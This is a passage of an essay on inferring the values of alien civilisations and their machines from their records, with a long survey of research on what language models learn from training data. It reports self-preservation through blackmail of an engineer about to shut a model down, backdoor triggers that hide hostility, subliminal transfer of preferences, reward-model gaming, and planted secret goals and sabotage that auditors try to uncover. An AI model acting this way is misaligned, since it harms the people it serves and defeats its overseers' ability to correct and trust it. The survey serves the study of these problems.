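Some realists reply to Street that her reasoning would also discredit beliefs that nobody wants to give up. David Enoch suggests that selection could have pushed our values towards the truth without anyone detecting that truth. Selection favours wanting what helps us survive, so if survival is generally good, selection would also have favoured wanting some things that are good. This supports convergence on the value of staying alive, but it doesn't obviously extend to the treatment of strangers.

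Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer made a more ambitious reply in 2012. They accept that evolution undermines many values, including egoism, but think that concern for the good of everyone survives. Selection is unlikely to have favoured such impartial concern, so they think people reach it by reasoning. Similarly, the ability to reason may have evolved because it helped people find food and avoid enemies, and people later used it to do higher mathematics.

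If the realist view is right, species with very different histories could reach the same moral conclusions, just as they could all discover that there is no largest prime number. The record would then matter less, because the agents would be moving towards the same truths from different starting points. Street's argument also makes the record a poorer guide, because reflective agents may abandon the values that selection gave them.

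The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians who disagree can usually find the faulty step in a proof, but moral philosophers have no equally reliable method, and experts in ethics were as influenced as anyone else by the order in which they read the boxcar cases. Human agreement about morality is also poor evidence that other species would agree, since people have similar brains and have influenced one another for thousands of years. A species might also recognise a moral truth without caring about it, just as the ethicists who condemned eating meat ate it anyway.

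A realist observer would still have to work out what the moral truths are. The observer's own evolved values would influence that work, so a human observer could easily mistake human preferences for conclusions that every rational species must reach.

### What an observer could still predict

Darwin's bee-like people show how much the choice between these views matters. An observer who reads the library can be certain that they consider it a duty to kill their brothers. The table lists what the observer could expect them to value after thousands of years of reflection.

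| View of reflection | What happens to the duty | What the observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| It leads each species to one result that depends on its own starting values | The duty survives unless it conflicts with something they care about more | How they rank their commitments when these conflict |
| It can lead the same species to many results | Some possible futures keep the duty and others drop it | Which conclusions nearly all the futures have in common |
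| It discredits values with evolutionary origins | They may stop believing in the duty but still feel the urge to kill | Whether they think duties must be objectively true |
| It leads every rational species to the moral truth | They give it up, if such killing is really wrong | What is morally true, and whether they act on what they learn |

The history of the species is most useful on the first view, because the species' starting values determine the result. For example, an observer who learned that these people also mourn their dead brothers would have some reason to think the duty might not last. On the second view, the same evidence would change how likely the duty is to last but couldn't settle whether it does.

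A convinced moral realist could try to predict these people's values after reflection by studying ethics, without using most of the evidence about them. But the realist would still need their cultural records to find out whether they change their behaviour when they lose an argument. On all four views, an observer can safely predict that they would stop drinking from lead pipes if they knew what lead was doing to them, as long as they still wanted to live.

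## Artificial agents and their training records

After thousands of years of reflection, a species may have handed its decisions to machines, or machines may have replaced it. What happens in its part of the galaxy would then depend on the machines' values.

*Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003) argues that this is true of almost every civilisation. Dick, a historian of astronomy, calls the result a *postbiological universe*, in which most intelligence is artificial. He reasons that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years old, that technological civilisations probably last much longer than a century, and that cultural evolution is so much faster than biological evolution that it will eventually produce artificial minds. He thinks any society that can increase its intelligence will do so, or endanger itself by failing to.

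Dick expects the change to take no more than about 1,000 years from the first computers. A civilisation that lasts a billion years would be biological for a millionth of that time, so he estimates that one civilisation in a million is biological. The estimate depends heavily on how long civilisations last. If they last 10,000 years on average, one in ten is still biological. Dick also admits that no theory of cultural evolution can predict our own culture's future, let alone an alien one's.

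In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) thinks minds running on computers would lose most of the wants that evolution gave their makers. They have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect, and they can copy themselves easily. He finds it inconsistent to explain human expansion by natural selection and then expect machines to go on expanding. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads without limit, with a "city-state", which stays compact and uses its resources more and more efficiently. He expects most advanced civilisations to be city-states.

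However, the selection for expansion that Buhler describes can act on machines without genes, as long as they copy themselves and differ in how strongly they tend to spread. City-states could therefore be the most common kind of civilisation and still control very little of the universe. Makers might also give their machines biological wants, on purpose or by training them on books that describe such wants. Dick allows that a machine's purposes could come from its makers' programming or its own later evolution.

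Suppose an observer is 95% sure that a species valued helping strangers, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it passed its values on to its machines. If it failed, there is a 5% chance that the machines care about strangers anyway. The overall chance that they care is then about 59%. Certainty that the species valued helping strangers would raise this only to 62%, but learning that the species had a 90% chance of passing on its values would raise it to 86%. The observer would therefore learn more from the machines' training data than from more fossils. Some of that data may already be in the package's cultural records, because the species may have trained its machines on its own writing.

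### A record that can be rerun

Researchers can directly test an inference from an agent's origins to its values only for artificial agents, whose training they can record. A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which usually start out random. During *pretraining*, the network learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples, or reward it for good answers. They can keep all the data and save copies of the network throughout training.

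Researchers can also change one thing, train the network again and question the new network. Lenski could rerun evolution this way with bacteria, but nobody can do it with a civilisation. Pope, who thinks values come from learning rather than directly from selection, would consider this better evidence than anything in the fossil record.

The tests measure what a model says and does, so separating its values from its planner is still a problem. A model that gives harmful advice might want to cause harm or might be bad at giving advice. Researchers usually look for the same tendency in many situations, which makes a simple mistake a less likely explanation.

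### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model about subjects other than programming, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

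They also trained models on two comparison datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the hostility did not appear after training on either. In the educational examples, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The code alone therefore can't explain the hostility, which depended on whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

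In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and it was hostile only then. Anyone who questioned it without knowing the trigger would have thought it harmless.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. They were rating surprise rather than making forecasts, but they would hardly have given those ratings if they had expected the results.

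The result is easy to explain afterwards. Someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing could have learned this. The explanation is plausible, but as with many evolutionary stories, nobody had to commit to it in advance.

The effect also varies between models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on secure and insecure code. Before training, it gave unsafe answers to 41% of prompts designed to elicit them. This rose to 45% after training on insecure code and 48% after secure code. Their test measured how easily people could provoke the model, not whether it volunteered hostile opinions, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. But an observer who had read about GPT-4o and expected insecure code to do more damage than secure code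 would have been wrong.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

A careful reader might have been suspicious of the insecure code, but Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also acquire a preference from data in which a reader would notice nothing unusual. They called this *subliminal learning*.

The experiment uses a *teacher* model that has a strong preference, such as a love of owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a version in which researchers give the teacher this preference through its instructions, then ask it to continue short lists of random numbers. They filter the lists and fine-tune a *student* model on them. The student then names owls more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

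Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case where teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher is the original network plus a small change that gives it a preference for owls, and this change also slightly affects which numbers it produces. Training the student to produce those numbers shifts its weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, because both started from the same place, so the student develops a preference for owls too. They found no such effect between models that started from different weights.

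A shared starting point for teacher and student helps a lot but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with versions of a small model, Pythia, that differ in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

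| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The gain is the increase in the probability that a student names the teacher's favourite animal. Even when teacher and student shared neither, far more students beat the controls than chance could explain, and one gained 61 percentage points. But numbers that give one network a strong preference for dogs usually have almost no effect on a network with a different starting point.

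Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in another family of models, OLMo. Somebody with the teacher's lists could easily make the same count, but would find nothing in the frequencies to suggest a dog.

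Knowing what the teacher wants isn't enough to predict what its students will learn, either. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a love of bears by training them on documents that mentioned such a love. Students then learned from the probabilities the teachers gave to each possible next word. When the statements about bears were moved from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about as fond of bears, but their students picked up much less of the preference. Similarly, an observer who knew exactly what a species wanted might still misjudge what its machines had learned from it.

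### Examples and reasons

Training data can also be ambiguous because it fits more than one value. A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might be learning to like affordable things, American things or only cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two sets of documents. One set attributed a list of cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed the same list to an attachment to America. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

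The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly, so both stages contributed. An observer could have predicted these results from the cheese conversations together with the documents, which came earlier in the training record, but not from the conversations alone.

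Anthropic has found that explanations can also matter more than examples of good behaviour. Its Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one, a model working as a company's assistant learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use as blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

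They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the assistant also behaved well but more often discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on these reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant, which faced no temptations itself, gave them thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader check for bad behaviour.

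The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues asked Claude to rewrite each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they left out this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons alone made the difference. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they tested only Anthropic's models.

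They think the blackmail came from a gap in training. Claude had learned to behave well in conversations but had little practice using tools on its own, so in the tests it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, probably from science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario called it by a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the constitution and new stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

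This makes a library harder to use as evidence of values. An observer who wants to know what the merchants valued should trust their account books more than their sermons. But if somebody trained a machine on both, the sermons might influence its values more than the account books would, and so might any novels about machines that rebel against their makers.

### Forecasts made before training

In 2026 several groups tried to predict what a model would learn before training it. Wang and colleagues used datasets that looked harmless but gave models trained on them a preference for a particular animal, place or politician. They ran the model on the data before training and averaged its internal activity, then added this average to the model's activity while asking it about its favourites. This takes much less compute than training. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage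 of answers that named the preferred animal, place or politician.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The method correctly predicted that Reagan would become more popular, but not that he would dominate almost completely. New York became much less popular, but this also happened after training on ordinary data, so the hidden preference wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues tried adding the average at several strengths and reported the best result, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Still, it did better than searching the data for keywords or asking GPT-4o to read it, which found nothing.

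In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model on one value changes its others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained separate copies of four models on one value at a time, and measured the effect on the rest. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when applying each value predicted this much better, with a correlation of up to 0.45.

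In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 24 traits, one trait at a time with 50 examples each, and compared several ways of predicting the side effects.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| Other models trained on the same examples | 0.71 |
| The same model trained on other traits | 0.58 |
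| The same model told to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

Some side effects were the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training them to claim to be sentient made them more protective of their own existence. Hunter and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for showing a trait had different side effects from training it on examples, so an observer would need to know the training method as well as the data.

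Hunter and colleagues found that the best predictor of the outcome in one network was the outcome in another, much as Gómez and colleagues used related species to estimate human violence. Both methods need a case related to the one being predicted. All three of Hunter and colleagues' models had learned from human writing, and two were versions of the same model, but nobody has a network that learned from alien writing.

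Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built the largest test, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. Each question asks whether training a certain model on a certain dataset would make one of these behaviours noticeably more common. A forecaster's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a case where this happened than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Leading AI models scored between 48% and 65%, and models predicting their own behaviour scored 45%.

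Chen and colleagues' own system scored 80%. In this system, an AI reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often that kind of behaviour usually appears and how prone the model was to it before training. The researchers tested the system on datasets it had never seen and on models more capable than those it had learned from. Differences between datasets mattered more than differences between models.

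These are good results for a method that never trains the model in question. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, and it is unclear how well the forecasts apply to open conversation. The system also had to learn its formula from hundreds of cases in which researchers had trained a model and seen the result. An observer who receives one package has no collection of other machine civilisations with known outcomes to learn from.

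### Audits for planted goals

Researchers have also tested whether investigators can discover a goal deliberately trained into a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the automated system that graded its answers. It tried to do this partly by exploiting the system's supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Four teams then tried to discover the aim. Three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed.

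*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI investigators that later attempted the same task. The most important tools were a search engine for the training data and methods for reading the network's internal activity. An investigator working alone found the aim 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%.

Investigators without access to the training data have had mixed results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model was allowed ten guesses and identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI to write the beginnings of many different texts for the model to complete.

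Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report an easier case, in which three models had learned to sabotage Anthropic but had not been trained to hide what they were doing. A person working with an AI investigator identified all three and did not accuse either of two harmless models.

These audits don't measure how much the training data helps by itself, because the fourth team in the 2025 experiment lacked both the data and the weights, and Sheshadri and colleagues used different models and goals. The planted aim was also unusually easy to look for, because Marks and colleagues had trained the model on documents that described the grading system's quirks in words, whereas searching lists of numbers for a preference for owls would have found nothing.

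An observer of a distant civilisation is in the opposite position from the AuditBench investigator, because they have the machines' training data but no model to question. If a search of the data turned up something suspicious, the observer couldn't check it by questioning the machines. They could train a copy and question that instead, but only if they knew enough about the original network and how its makers had trained it.

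### Starting networks, genomes and upbringing

The same data can produce different values in networks that start out different. In the cheese experiment, the two networks differed because they had already been trained on different documents, which a complete training record would include. In some of the experiments with numbers, the networks differed in their original random weights, which even complete training data would not reveal.

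A developer who keeps the starting weights, the data, its order and the training settings can repeat the training and get nearly the same network. The full record therefore determines the machine's values, or at least everything about the machine that its values could depend on. The data may not be enough without the starting weights, although the results from Chen, Hunter and their colleagues suggest that different networks often change in similar ways when they learn from the same examples. The random starting weights seem to matter more when the data contains only a faint signal, as the lists of numbers did.

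A network's starting weights and training partly resemble an animal's genome and upbringing. In both cases, an observer needs to know what the learner was like before the experience. Neither random starting weights nor a genome describes what the resulting agent will want.

Natural selection shaped the genome over millions of generations, so some wants are much more likely than others before an animal has learned anything. A neural network starts from random weights, which have no such history. Nearly all the differences in attitude between pretrained networks come from their training data, so a pretrained network is more like an adult with a long education than a newborn. An observer would therefore learn more about the origin of a machine's values from its training data than about the origin of an animal's wants from a record of its early life.

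An animal's genes build its reward circuitry, which stays broadly the same throughout its life, but a machine's developers choose its rewards and can change them halfway through training or add new ones years later. An observer who had all of the training text but not the developers' notes might still not know which answers the developers had rewarded.

Machines may also train their own successors. Developers already train new models on text that older ones produced, and a civilisation in Dick's postbiological universe might have done this for millions of generations. The species' library would then be as far removed from its present machines as the earliest fossils are from the species. If each machine started from a copy of the previous one, preferences could pass through every generation in training data that contains no reference to them.
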